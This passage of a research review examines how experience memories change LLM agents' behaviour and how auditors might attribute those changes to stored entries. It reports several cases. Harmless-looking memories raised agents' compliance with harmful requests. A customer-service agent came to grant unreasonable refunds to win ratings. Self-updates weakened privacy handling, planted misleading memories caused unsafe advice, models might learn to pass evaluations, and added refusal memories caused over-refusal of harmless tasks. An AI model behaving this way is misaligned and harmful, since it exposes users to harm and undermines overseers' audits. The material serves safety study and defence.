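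- G-Memory serves a team of agents. It holds lessons and two kinds of raw experience, one prepared beforehand and one from the team's own work.

The researchers then damaged the memories in several ways:

| Intervention | Type of experience | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | raw or condensed | The introductory heading with nothing under it |
| Shuffled | raw | The steps of each record in random order |
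| Corrupted | condensed | Lessons with key words replaced by error codes |
| Irrelevant | raw or condensed | Records of other tasks, or general remarks unrelated to the task |
| Filler | condensed | Rows of symbols |

In one example, the original lesson is to look up a person's exact name to avoid confusing two similar people. The irrelevant version is "Literature contains various genres and styles." In another condition, the researchers removed the whole block, including its heading.

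Agents depended strongly on raw experience and much less on lessons. The results for G-Memory on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, are typical:

| Model | Change to the memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | none | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | team's own records emptied | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | prepared records replaced by irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | lessons replaced by filler | 77.6% |
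| GPT-5.2 | none | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | team's own records shuffled | 47.0% |

For Qwen3-235B, irrelevant records cost 41 tasks, and filler in place of the lessons cost one.

In a test of six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger models solved more tasks but were still far more sensitive to damage in the records than in the lessons. Each model wrote its own lessons, so the larger models should have had better lessons to work with.

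ReasoningBank stores no raw records, so it can be used to check whether raw records crowd out the lessons. When Zhao and colleagues removed its lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded less often on all four groups of web tasks. When they instead replaced the lessons with corrupted lessons, irrelevant remarks or symbols, success barely fell and sometimes rose. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were similarly insensitive to the content. The agent apparently benefited from having a block of supposed experience in its input, whatever the block contained. An auditor could therefore find that two ReasoningBank stores differ in almost every line but produce nearly the same success rate.

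### Three proposed causes

The first proposed cause is that many lessons are too vague or fit the task badly. The researchers examined web tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. They sorted the failures into distraction from the user's goal, reliance on wrong assumptions about the page, and premature conclusions. Distraction accounted for 61% to 87% of the failures in two Qwen3 models, depending on the website. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were more mixed, and half of those on map tasks were premature conclusions.

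In one of these cases, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. One of the agent's stored lessons was to avoid opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed this lesson and reported $2,126.32. Without the stored lessons, it opened the details of a different order and gave the correct figure, $365.42.

The second proposed cause lies in how the model processes its input. The researchers estimated how much each part of the input influenced the output, using a method called integrated gradients. For a part s of the input,

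influence(s) = (1/|s|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · |∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ|

Here |s| is the number of tokens in the part, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention from output token j to input token i. L is the prediction error, so the last term measures how sensitive the error is to that attention. In practice, the researchers used an approximation that needs less compute and relies on gradients alone. With ExpeL, the lessons had little influence in any layer, the raw records had moderate influence, and the agent's current run dominated the later layers.

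This measurement could underestimate the lessons' influence. It averages over tokens, so one decisive sentence in a long list has little effect on the result. The researchers also took it just before the agent's final action, when a lesson may already have shaped the earlier steps of the run. The method would attribute that influence to the run itself.

The third proposed cause is that some tasks don't require memory. On two sets of 100 factual questions that need several steps of reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered 62 and 48 correctly with ExpeL's memory intact. When either the lessons or the raw records were damaged, it answered 63 to 65 and 43 to 47 correctly. The model probably knew enough to answer without either.

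### What a steady success rate can hide

An agent may be using its lessons even if its success rate stays the same when symbols replace them. If lessons help on some tasks and mislead on others, replacing them removes both effects and may leave the average unchanged. In the refund case, the agent followed a lesson exactly. The first proposed cause therefore fits poorly with the idea that agents mostly disregard what they have condensed.

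Another limitation is that the experiments measure success, while an audit of how an agent works needs to measure its behavior, such as which tests it runs before a commit. The experiments are fairly small even for measuring success. If two sets of runs on 134 tasks were independent, a gap in success rate of up to about ten percentage points could be due to chance.

Recorded actions give firmer evidence that a store diff can overstate change. In the MemUse experiments, agents left most of the relevant entries unused, so an auditor can't assume that a long list of new lessons means a large change in behaviour.

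Relying on reading the stored text is also difficult because the agents' success depended least on the condensed lessons, which are short enough to review, and much more on the raw records, which are far longer.

### Harmless memories and unsafe behaviour

The opposite error, approving an entry that makes the agent less safe, is more worrying. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful behaviour. They studied several ways this can happen, including through changes to weights and tools, but their memory experiments did not change the weights.

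In the first, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through the repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and condensed its experience into strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these strategies in its input:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

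In the remaining 25% of cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor produced what was requested. The strategies came from ordinary bug fixes, so a reviewer would have had little reason to connect them with malicious software.

The second experiment tested whether agents would repeat shortcuts that had earned good results. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had memories in which reassurance had worked well, and it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Seven models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories for this purpose, the figure measures how strongly such memories can mislead a model, not how often an agent would collect them by itself.

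A third experiment let the memory grow through 100 simulated customer-service conversations and tested the agent with ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly became unsafe at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings. A store diff for those ten rounds would have contained a true record of the refund among other ordinary conversations. The exact timing means little because there was only one simulation with ten questions, but the case shows that a small addition to the store can come before a large change in behaviour.

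The group behind the faithfulness study also examined safety. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents gather experience from harmless tasks only, either 812 web tasks or 269 household ones. They then gave the agents harmful requests. Their first memory system, Agent Workflow Memory, prepares reusable procedures in advance. With it, attack success rose for all seven models on all three safety tests. Some of the results were:

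| Model | Harmful browser tasks, without memory | With memory | Hazardous household tasks, without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 77.0% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The browser test has only 100 tasks, so Claude's six-point rise, taken by itself, could be chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for 21 increases out of 21.

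The researchers also tracked safety over time with ReasoningBank. In the household setting, attack success rose sharply during the first tasks and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 web tasks, attack success for Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%. An auditor who compared the store only with last month's version could miss an early rise like this, since both versions would already contain most of the change, so the comparison has to include a version from the agent's first days.

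The entries look innocuous. In one household prompt, they were titled "Prioritize Task-Related Objects", "Locate the Target Object Before Interaction" and "Extra Steps May Not Harm Task Completion", and were followed by a request to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. No single title suggests danger, and the advice under them covers things like finding a desk lamp before switching it on.

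According to Zhao and colleagues, the agent learns from such entries how to continue a task, but seldom when to stop. In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine entries at a time were less safe than those that retrieved one or three. Annotators also examined cases where memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For every model, most of these cases involved either a general procedure or a step, such as lighting something, that was safe in its original setting but hazardous in the new one.

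In the other cases, memory had corrected the format of the agent's answer, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. These format corrections made up 39% of Claude's cases on the household test. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore comes from agents becoming more competent at tasks they had not been refusing on principle.

### Meaning, or the mere presence of advice?

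To control for input length, the safety study removed the ReasoningBank entries and lengthened the system instructions by the same average amount. On the browser test, the attack success rate for GPT-4o was 37% without memory, 51% with memory and 38% with longer instructions. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 48%, 64% and 49%, so input length alone does not explain the increase with memory in either model.

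The control's added instructions elaborated on the original ones, including any safety requirements, which might have made the agent more careful. The faithfulness study had also tried irrelevant entries and rows of symbols under the usual heading, but the researchers here did not. Their result could therefore reflect the meaning of the stored advice, or the presence of any block labelled as past experience.

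Two studies of ReasoningBank seem to conflict. One found that the content of its lessons made little difference to success on ordinary web tasks, while the other found that its lessons raised attack success on harmful tasks by ten points or more in several models. The findings could both be right, because advice about finishing a task may add little when the agent would attempt the task anyway, but have more effect when the agent might otherwise refuse.

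The studies' estimates of influence also differ. Retrieved entries strongly influenced Qwen3-32B across its layers in the safety study, but lessons had little influence on the same model in the faithfulness study. However, the inputs were different, because the ExpeL lessons shared the input with raw records and the current run, whereas the safety study's input had neither as a separate part.

Researchers could run a simple experiment that is still missing, in which agents get the same harmful requests with real lessons, irrelevant lessons or filler, all under the same heading. If filler raised attack success as much as real lessons did, no reviewer could find the cause in the wording of any entry. If only real lessons raised it, careful reading might still help, provided reviewers learned what to look for.

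### More recent models

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's simulated email, calendars, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first carried out everyday tasks and could update its instruction files, memory procedures or tools as it worked. The researchers then turned off further updates and ran the same safety tests on this agent and on a paired agent that had never updated itself.

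The updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the paired agents failed none. The paired agents' perfect score is partly due to selection, because the researchers had searched for tests that the paired agent would pass and the updated one would fail. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks tried during the search. In 3,435 attempts each, the updated agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the paired agents 833 times (24%). Even this may exaggerate the difference in ordinary use, because tasks were repeatedly revised during the search to make only the updated agent fail.

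In the selected tests, agents completed 47.2% of the tasks with the updates and 35.7% without them. A company would therefore have reason to keep updates that also caused safety failures, and a reviewer might see evidence that the updates worked.

### The same records delivered to different tasks

Understanding a memory entry is not enough to predict its effect, which also depends on where the agent receives it. *CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) measured this with a memory of tested corrections. When an agent's action fails, the system returns to the same starting point and tries small edits. It stores an edit if a test, proof checker or similar program confirms an improvement.

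In the paper's example, a user wants a list of people aged at least 18, and the agent writes a database query with the condition "age > 18", which is then corrected to "age >= 18". The record contains both versions, the results of the check and a rule that the correction should be reused only when the request includes the boundary value. The same correction would be wrong for a request about people strictly over 18.

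The researchers then varied which decisions received the stored records. Matched retrieval assigned records by their recorded situation and conditions, and shuffled retrieval assigned them to other decisions. The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, on the model gpt-oss-120b. ReAct acts and responds to feedback, and Reflexion also writes notes about earlier attempts.

| Retrieval | Actions changed per record | Harmful changes per record | Change in ReAct's score | Change in Reflexion's score |
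|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.29 | 0.03 | +18.5 points | +8.2 points |
| Shuffled | 0.21 | 0.17 | −1.1 points | −0.9 points |

About one change in ten was harmful with matched retrieval, compared with about four in five with shuffled retrieval, even though every record described a correction that had worked. The stored text was the same in both conditions, so a store diff would be empty. Real retrieval systems rarely fail as badly as a shuffle, so a difference this large is an extreme case.

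Instructions outside the memory entries also affect what the agent does. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision, attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1% and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, with the same strategies in the input. The agent was still much less safe than it had been without memory. To predict behaviour from stored text, a reader would need at least the fixed instruction and the delivery log as well as the entries.

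### Better reviewers and stricter writing rules

Supporters of legible memory can reply that these failures come from careless reading and loose writing, which developers could improve. Some updates in SEABench support this reply. One agent rewrote a tool to make hiding private details optional instead of the default. Harmful changes to instruction files often contained broad phrases such as "always" or "all future". A trained reviewer could flag both. But Das and colleagues found these patterns in updates that had already led to failures, and they do not report how many harmless updates contain the same phrases.

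*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about automated reviewers by planting misleading entries in the memories of nine models. Most of the content was accurate, but an entry might omit a warning or turn one person's experience into general advice, such as drinking coffee to cure headaches. On questions of this kind, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 49% of the time in the first round. When it could also search the web and correct its memory, the figure fell to 16%.

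The planted memories caused much of the harm on these questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67.0% of them with the planted memories and 27.3% without any memory. The benchmark's tool-using tasks are less informative, because Qwen3-32B failed about as often without memory (78.3%) as with it (77.1%).

The result is less encouraging for reviewers because most models became worse at identifying the misleading entries over three rounds of use, and because the planted entries contained a definite error or omission that a reviewer could in principle find. An instruction to locate a lamp before switching it on has no such flaw.

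Stricter rules for writing records might help more. Pu and colleagues tested their agents on requests that resembled an earlier one but for which the old correction was wrong. When they removed the conditions for reuse from the records, the rate of harmful use rose from 11.8% to 34.2%. But their retrieval software also uses these conditions to exclude unsuitable records, so the benefit may come mostly from better selection rather than from how the model reads the text.

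A similar rule could change the coding agent's entry C to read "The full suite takes 40 minutes and module tests caught the bug. Applies to this bug only. Does not replace the full suite before a commit." The new entry would be easier for the auditor to assess, and the agent might be less likely to turn a fact about one repair into a habit.

Another rule could require agents to record when they should stop. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar in their safety study by adding memories of refused harmful requests. These memories limited the rise in attack success, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless web tasks, apparently because it refused too often. A rule that makes the stored text look safer can therefore make an agent less useful in ways that also appear only in tests.

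None of these experiments asked reviewers to predict behaviour from the text before anyone measured it. A direct test could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect pairs of old and new stores from working agents, and choose a list of behaviours to measure, such as running the full suite.
2. Reviewers read each store diff and give a probability p that each behaviour will change by more than a stated amount.
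3. A separate team runs the agents with both stores, with repeated runs and neutral entries as controls, and records whether each behaviour changed (y = 1) or not (y = 0).
4. The researchers score the predictions by their average squared error, (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A score of 0 would be perfect, and a reviewer who always answered 50% would score 0.25. A second group of reviewers should see only the number and type of changed entries. If the readers of the full text did no better than this group, the wording would not have helped them predict. A third group could also see the fixed instruction and the delivery log. If its predictions were much better, the main problem would be missing information about delivery.

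The same design could test rules for writing the stored text. Agents would condense the same sessions under loose and strict rules, and researchers would check whether the strict rules improved reviewers' predictions as well as the agents' behaviour. Random variation between runs limits how well any reviewer can score, and researchers could estimate this limit by checking how well half of the runs predict the other half.

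### Testing the whole course of learning

If neither the text nor a single test reliably predicts later behaviour, evaluators could study how an agent changes over time. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper about systems that learn through their input, memory or changes to their weights. They object that evaluators currently assess an AI system at release, as if it would not change afterwards. This approach assumes that the result will hold later and for every user. Neither assumption is safe when a system learns separately from each person's requests.

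They suggest that evaluation should aim both to describe the range of behaviours a system could develop and to forecast how its behaviour will change. For the coding agent, an evaluator could start many copies from the same store and give each a different simulated month of repairs. If most copies with slow test suites stopped running them, the company could expect the habit to appear elsewhere. If only one copy did, the habit would depend more on a particular sequence of events. The customer-service simulation and the ReasoningBank experiments are small steps in this direction, since both measured safety repeatedly as the memory grew.

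Detecting a moderate change in one habit takes about 60 runs at each checkpoint, so testing 20 simulated histories with ten checkpoints each would take about 12,000 runs. The sample could still miss the history that matters. Das and colleagues note that identical tasks can lead an agent to make the intended update in one run, a different one in another and none in a third. Simulated users may also reward different behaviour from real users, which would bias any forecast based on them.

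Testing a system that learns can change what it learns. A blog post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), warns that a model that keeps updating its weights might learn to pass evaluations without becoming safer. Evaluators can avoid this with an agent that has a memory store by testing a copy that cannot write to its memory, much as SEABench does.

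The post treats memory as the easier case because people can delete a harmful document from a store but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Deleting the document requires first recognising that it is harmful, and the candidates in the household experiments included ordinary-looking advice, such as finding a lamp before turning it on.

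## Can a change be assigned to one stored entry?

If an entry that looks harmless can change what an agent does, an auditor has to look for it by experiment. The simplest experiment removes one entry at a time. Let v(S) be the outcome when the agent works with the set of entries S, for example the share of repairs in which the coding agent runs the full test suite. For a store N, the leave-one-out effect of entry i is

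d(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

A negative effect means that the agent runs the suite less often because of the entry.

Suppose the auditor puts A back into the new store and the agent still skips the full suite. The auditor then removes C, but the agent still receives D, which is nearly the same, and skips the suite. Removing only D or only B also changes nothing. The leave-one-out effects of B, C and D are all zero, although removing C and D together would make the agent run the full suite again.

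### Sharing the harm between redundant entries

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *MeClear* that leave-one-out fails in this way whenever harmful entries can substitute for each other. They assume that either of two entries alone lowers the outcome by Δ, and that having both does no further harm. Removing one then changes nothing, because the other still lowers the outcome by Δ.

The Shapley value avoids the problem. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Starting from an empty set, the auditor adds the entries one at a time, records how much each addition changes the outcome, and averages over every possible order. With harm of size 1, the calculation for C and D is:

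| Order | Change on adding C | Change on adding D |
|---|---|---|
| C, then D | −1 | 0 |
| D, then C | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The two values add up to −1, the whole harm. If r entries can stand in for each other, each has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of −Δ/r.

For n entries, the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the entries of S come before i. Each entry can be in or out, so an exact calculation needs the outcome for 2ⁿ sets. The four changed entries in the coding agent's store give 16 sets, or 320 runs at 20 repairs per set. Twenty entries would give more than a million sets.

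A value of −1/2 does not tell the auditor how to repair the store. Suppose instead that C and D are harmless separately and make the agent skip the suite only when it reads both. Whichever entry comes second now brings the whole harm, so each again has a Shapley value of −1/2. But here removing either entry is enough, whereas redundant entries must both go. An interaction score separates the two cases:

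I(C, D) = v(C and D) − v(C) − v(D) + v(neither)

If the entries are redundant, the score is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1. If they do harm only together, it is −1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −1. Yang and colleagues average this score over random orders, but use the average only to describe a fault, not to choose what to remove.

### How well MeClear finds planted faults

MeClear estimates each entry's Shapley value from 16 random orderings of the entries. It then removes the most harmful entries from the agent's input, one at a time, and checks whether the answer improves. The removal applies only to that question and leaves the store unchanged.

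The researchers planted false entries among memories of ten long simulated conversations, which gave 745 test cases. The agent received five entries for each question. A case counted as recovered if the agent answered correctly in two separate trials after the removal:

| Planted fault | Cases | Recovered by leave-one-out | Recovered by MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
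| Two redundant entries | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two entries harmful only together | 85 | about 92% | 91.8% |

The figure of about 92% is calculated from leave-one-out's overall rate of 56.8%. MeClear's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from redundant faults. The researchers kept a redundant case only if each false entry could spoil the answer on its own. The test shows that the method works on such pairs, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in real stores.

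The Shapley formula may matter less than removing several entries at once. ContextCite, an older method, removes random sets of passages and fits a simple model to the results. It recovered 81.5% of all cases, compared with 82.3% for MeClear, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model that judged the entries by reading them recovered about 44%.

Five entries have only 32 subsets, and 16 random orders pass through about 28 of them on average, so MeClear was close to an exact calculation in this test. With more entries, it would have to estimate from a smaller share of the subsets. Under the paper's worst-case formula, about 1,060 orders are needed to guarantee an error below 0.1 for all five entries with 95% confidence.

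MeClear's estimates also differ from the theorem's values. In one case, the correct answer was that some dogs were confused by snow, and two false entries described them as excited or thrilled. Either entry alone reduced the agent's score from 1 to 0, so the theorem gives −0.5 for each. MeClear estimated −0.28 and −0.16, probably because many of the sampled subsets lacked the correct memory, and the agent would have answered wrongly in those subsets even without the false entries.

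### A cheaper model and a language model as judge

Running a capable agent on every subset is expensive, so Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemLens*, use a small model in its place. Their system splits past conversations into sentences and estimates a Shapley value for each one. For a question q and a set of sentences S, the quantity it divides is

V(S) = score(answer to q with S) − score(answer to q with no memory)

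The small model, Qwen2.5-7B by default, writes the answers, and a language model scores them. The software groups subsets of sentences by size and samples from each group, with a budget of 20 to 100 samples. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of sentences instead of doubling with each added sentence. MemLens then stores only the sentences whose value exceeds a threshold.

This measures how much a sentence helps the small model. For a stronger agent, the estimate is too high if the agent already knows the fact, and too low if it can use a hint that the small model can't follow. *VibeMemBench* found that the same record can help one model and hinder another, so the estimate could even have the wrong sign.

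The judge also introduces errors. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) had one judge score the same 50 answers 20 times at its least random setting, and the share it marked correct ranged from 30% to 38%. Between 11% and 65% of the answers marked correct were refusals, depending on how the system managed its memory. With such a judge, an entry that made the agent refuse more often could appear valuable.

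Wei and colleagues tested MemLens on more than 2,000 simulated tutoring conversations about databases, with 500 test questions. They report a better balance between answer quality, speed and input length, but give no figures and do not compare their estimates with exact Shapley values. The coding agent's auditor does not need a judge, because the log shows whether the full suite ran. The auditor should still test the real agent rather than a smaller substitute.

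### Four effects from eight runs

*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) reduces the number of runs by choosing the subsets systematically. It studies agents that manage investment portfolios and retrieve four past experiences before each decision. Many such agents credit an experience with the profit that followed, but profit mostly reflects the market. In four tests, this credit had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the return of an equal-weight portfolio and almost none with the experience's effect on the decision.

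MemTrial instead drafts the same decision eight times, each with a different subset of four experiences, so that market conditions are the same for every draft. Of the 16 possible subsets, it uses only the eight that contain an even number of experiences. This is a fractional factorial design, a standard way to measure several effects in few trials. Each experience appears in four of the eight drafts, and each pair appears in two. The estimated effect of an experience is the average result of the drafts with it minus the average result of the drafts without it.

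The saving has a price, which the coding agent illustrates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it runs the full suite only when it receives A and neither C nor D:

| Entries delivered | Full suite |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| A, B | yes |
| A, C | no |
| A, D | no |
| B, C | no |
| B, D | no |
| C, D | no |
| A, B, C, D | no |

Of the four sets with A, one leads to a full test, and none of the four without A does, so A's effect is +1/4. The same calculation for the other entries, compared with the result from all 16 sets, gives:

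| Entry | Effect from eight sets | Effect from all 16 sets |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| B | +1/4 | 0 |
| C | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| D | −1/4 | −1/4 |

B does nothing, but it receives as much credit as A. The only one of the eight sets that contains A without C or D also contains B, so the design cannot separate B's effect from the joint effect of A, C and D, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Running the eight remaining sets would correct the mistake.

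In two tests where Wu and colleagues drafted all 16 subsets, aliasing added only 13% to 17% to the noise variance of the estimates. Results from eight drafts correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with results from all 16. Redundant entries like those in the coding agent's store produce large joint effects, so its auditor has more reason to draft all 16.

This average difference over all 16 subsets is called the Banzhaf value. It weights every subset equally, while the Shapley value weights every order equally. For two redundant entries, the two values are equal. For three, each Banzhaf value is −1/4 and each Shapley value is −1/3, so only the Shapley values add up to the whole harm.

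Wu and colleagues checked their estimates in a partly artificial market where they had planted experiences of known quality. In one setting, after ten simulated years, MemTrial's learned values correlated with true quality at 0.81, compared with 0.08 for credit based on profit. The results were worse in real markets. In one stock-trading test, the experiences detectably changed the result on about 85% of days, but values learned from past days did not predict those of later days. MemTrial acts on its values only after they have predicted new dates, so it almost never acted on them in that test. An auditor could likewise find that C had a real effect on last week's repairs that does not recur next week.

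### What retrieval logs can and cannot determine

An auditor who can't rerun the agent has only a log of which entries it retrieved and how each task ended. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, asks which values such a log can determine in principle. In the simplest version of the model, the effects add up:

outcome = baseline + sum of the values of the retrieved entries + noise

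Many systems retrieve the same number of entries, k, for every task. If k is 3, raising every entry's value by 0.1 and lowering the baseline by 0.3 leaves each predicted outcome unchanged. The auditor can therefore use the log to determine at most the differences between entries, not whether a particular entry helps or harms. More data of the same kind would not help. Behnam proves that the result also holds when entries interact, and finds that none of 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks determined the value of any single entry.

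A different problem arises when two entries always arrive together, as C and D might because they are near copies. Suppose the log contains two kinds of repair:

| Entries retrieved | Share of repairs with the full suite |
|---|---|
| A | 95% |
| A, C, D | 10% |

The values of C and D must add up to −0.85. The log is equally consistent with C accounting for all of it, D accounting for all of it, or C having a value of −1 and D a value of +0.15. Standard regression software with a small penalty on large values would report −0.425 for each, but the even split comes from the penalty, not the data.

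Behnam's method, LEDGER, first checks from the retrieval counts which values the log determines. It estimates each of those values, with a margin of error, and marks the others as undetermined. It then treats entries with identical retrieval histories as one unit and estimates their total, which would be −0.85 for C and D. The grouping doesn't take meaning into account, so two unrelated entries with the same history would also form a unit.

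LEDGER also changes retrieval to make future logs more informative. It varies the number of entries retrieved and fills about 40% of the places with relevant entries that the agent has retrieved least often. On a shared store built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, this raised the share of entries with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%, while accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. Varying the number alone did not help, because a question's top three entries are also among its top five and top eight. Raising the values of the top entries and lowering the baseline can therefore leave every prediction unchanged.

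The additive model also fails in this audit if C and D can each end the habit alone. It then predicts twice the damage when both are present, which is impossible because either one already removes the habit completely. Behnam's more general model can include the effects of pairs of entries, but determining all of them takes at least three different retrieval sizes.

### Retrieving entries at random

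Leave-one-out reveals nothing about an entry that the agent never retrieves, just as a behaviour diff misses C when no test task delivers it. Behnam and Wang express this as a product:

effect of storing an entry = chance of retrieving it × effect once retrieved

The chance that the retriever returns a needed entry is often zero. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversation histories, it never returned 61 of the 113 entries needed to answer the questions.

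Behnam and Wang respond by randomizing part of retrieval. In their main experiment, the model receives six entries. Four come from the usual ranking, and the other two are drawn at random from a pool of 32 to 36, with each pool entry drawn almost equally often. The estimated effect of an entry is the average result when it is present minus the average when it is absent.

One question asked which streaming service a user had started most recently. An entry that mentioned a free trial of Disney+ ranked 23rd of 458. In 90 runs that randomly removed entries from the store, this entry never reached the input, so its estimated effect was exactly zero. Random retrieval included it six times and gave an estimate of +0.70, with a standard error of 0.33.

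Across all entries, the chance that a required entry scored higher than an unneeded one rose from 0.54 to 0.66. The two methods did about equally well on entries that ordinary retrieval already returned most of the time. But the researchers had built the pool to include the required entries, and none of the practical rules they tried for choosing a pool found many of them.

A live system that collects such data gives worse answers, because each random entry replaces a higher-ranked one. On 30 questions, the average score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.223 to 0.197. That fall could be due to chance, and 14 questions improved while 10 got worse. Most of the loss came from two questions for which ordinary retrieval had already found the right evidence. A coding agent could lose A in the same way just before a real commit, so the auditor should randomise in an isolated copy.

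The number of runs is another cost. It must be at least

runs = appearances needed per entry × pool size / random places

If each run has two places filled at random, it takes 80 runs for each of 32 entries to appear five times. A whole store of 487 entries would take about 1,218 runs.

Random retrieval can also make an entry look harmful when the real problem is that other entries are missing. To answer one question, the model had to add up a user's total hours of gaming from several entries. One of these correctly recorded 10 hours on one game and was needed for the total, but its estimated effect was −0.26 because the model tended to report 10 hours as the total when the other entries were absent.

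The estimates do not transfer well between tasks either. In a test with many questions about each conversation, estimates for a single question separated required entries from unneeded ones fairly well, with a score of 0.78. But no practical way of combining past estimates predicted what an entry would contribute to new questions. An auditor can therefore say that C changed a certain group of repairs, but has less basis for calling C harmful in general.

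### When a new entry pushes out an old one

A new entry can change behaviour even if the agent would have ignored its text. Suppose the coding agent retrieves only two entries per repair, and that C and D do no harm as long as it also reads A. On Wednesday it retrieves C and A. On Thursday it writes D, which ranks above A, and from then on it retrieves C and D. A is still in the store, but no longer reaches the model. Leave-one-out would blame D, because removing D brings A back. Two further tests would correct this:

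| Test | Entries delivered | Full suite |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday's store | C, A | yes |
| Thursday's store | C, D | no |
| Thursday's store, with neutral text in D's place | C, neutral text | no |
| Thursday's store, with room for three entries | C, D, A | yes |

Neutral text in D's place has the same effect as D, so D's wording did not cause the change. The agent changed because D left no room for A. MeClear could not detect this because it works only with entries the agent received. MemUse could not detect it either, because it opens a credit window only when an entry is delivered.

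LEDGER's accuracy figures measure displacement. On HotpotQA questions where ordinary retrieval had found all the evidence, LEDGER's less familiar entries displaced about one piece of evidence for every four questions, and accuracy fell by 6.9 points. On the remaining questions, they displaced almost none, and accuracy rose by 0.7 points.

The same competition arises as a store grows. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) gave agents a sequence of tasks in two simulated environments and found that old and new experiences competed for the limited space in the model's input. Misapplied experience did the most damage on the hardest cases. Organising the memory more finely did not reliably solve the problem, since some designs that helped most with new tasks also caused severe forgetting of old ones. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe agents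 forgetting as experience accumulates, and report better performance after merging similarly structured records. For the coding agent, merging C and D into one entry would free a place for A, provided the merged text did not include an instruction to skip the suite.

Some systems make competition between entries worse by never removing any. When Behnam and Wang replayed 55 conversation histories through Mem0, it added 11,651 memories and did not update or delete any, so outdated facts stayed beside their replacements. The models that rank entries placed the current fact above the outdated one in 46% to 56% of pairs, which is close to chance.

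### One entry, a group or the retrieval rule

The auditor can assign a change to a single entry if removing that entry alters the agent's behaviour while the rest of the delivered text stays the same, and if the result repeats on new repairs. C would meet this standard if D did not exist.

A change is assigned to a group of entries when removing any one of them makes no difference but removing several does. More runs will not single out C or D, because each is sufficient to produce the change. If the auditor has only a log in which C and D always appear together, the change can again be assigned only to the group, but a new experiment could separate their effects. Delivering C without D might show that only C matters.

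The retrieval rule causes the change when neutral text has the same effect as the suspected entry and restoring a displaced entry brings back the old behaviour. It also causes the change when two agents with the same store behave differently because one retrieves more entries or ranks them differently.

In the coding agent's case, the group may include a deletion. Suppose again that the agent runs the full suite only when it receives A and neither C nor D. Then deleting A, adding C and adding D are each enough to end the habit. By the formula for redundant entries, each change has a Shapley value of −1/3 and a leave-one-out effect of 0. An auditor who reversed the changes one at a time would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the change in behavior had nothing to do with memory.

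## Do interpretability tools read context as they read training?

Once the auditor has traced the coding agent's new habit to entries C and D, the activation diff might show how those entries cause it. C may make the agent hastier or more trusting of module tests. To find out, the auditor could measure how far C moves the activations along a direction that represents haste. This only works if the direction still represents haste when C is in the input. Researchers often identify such directions with short prompts and have used some of them to study fine-tuning, but a direction that works in those settings may not work with a memory in the input.

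### Persona vectors

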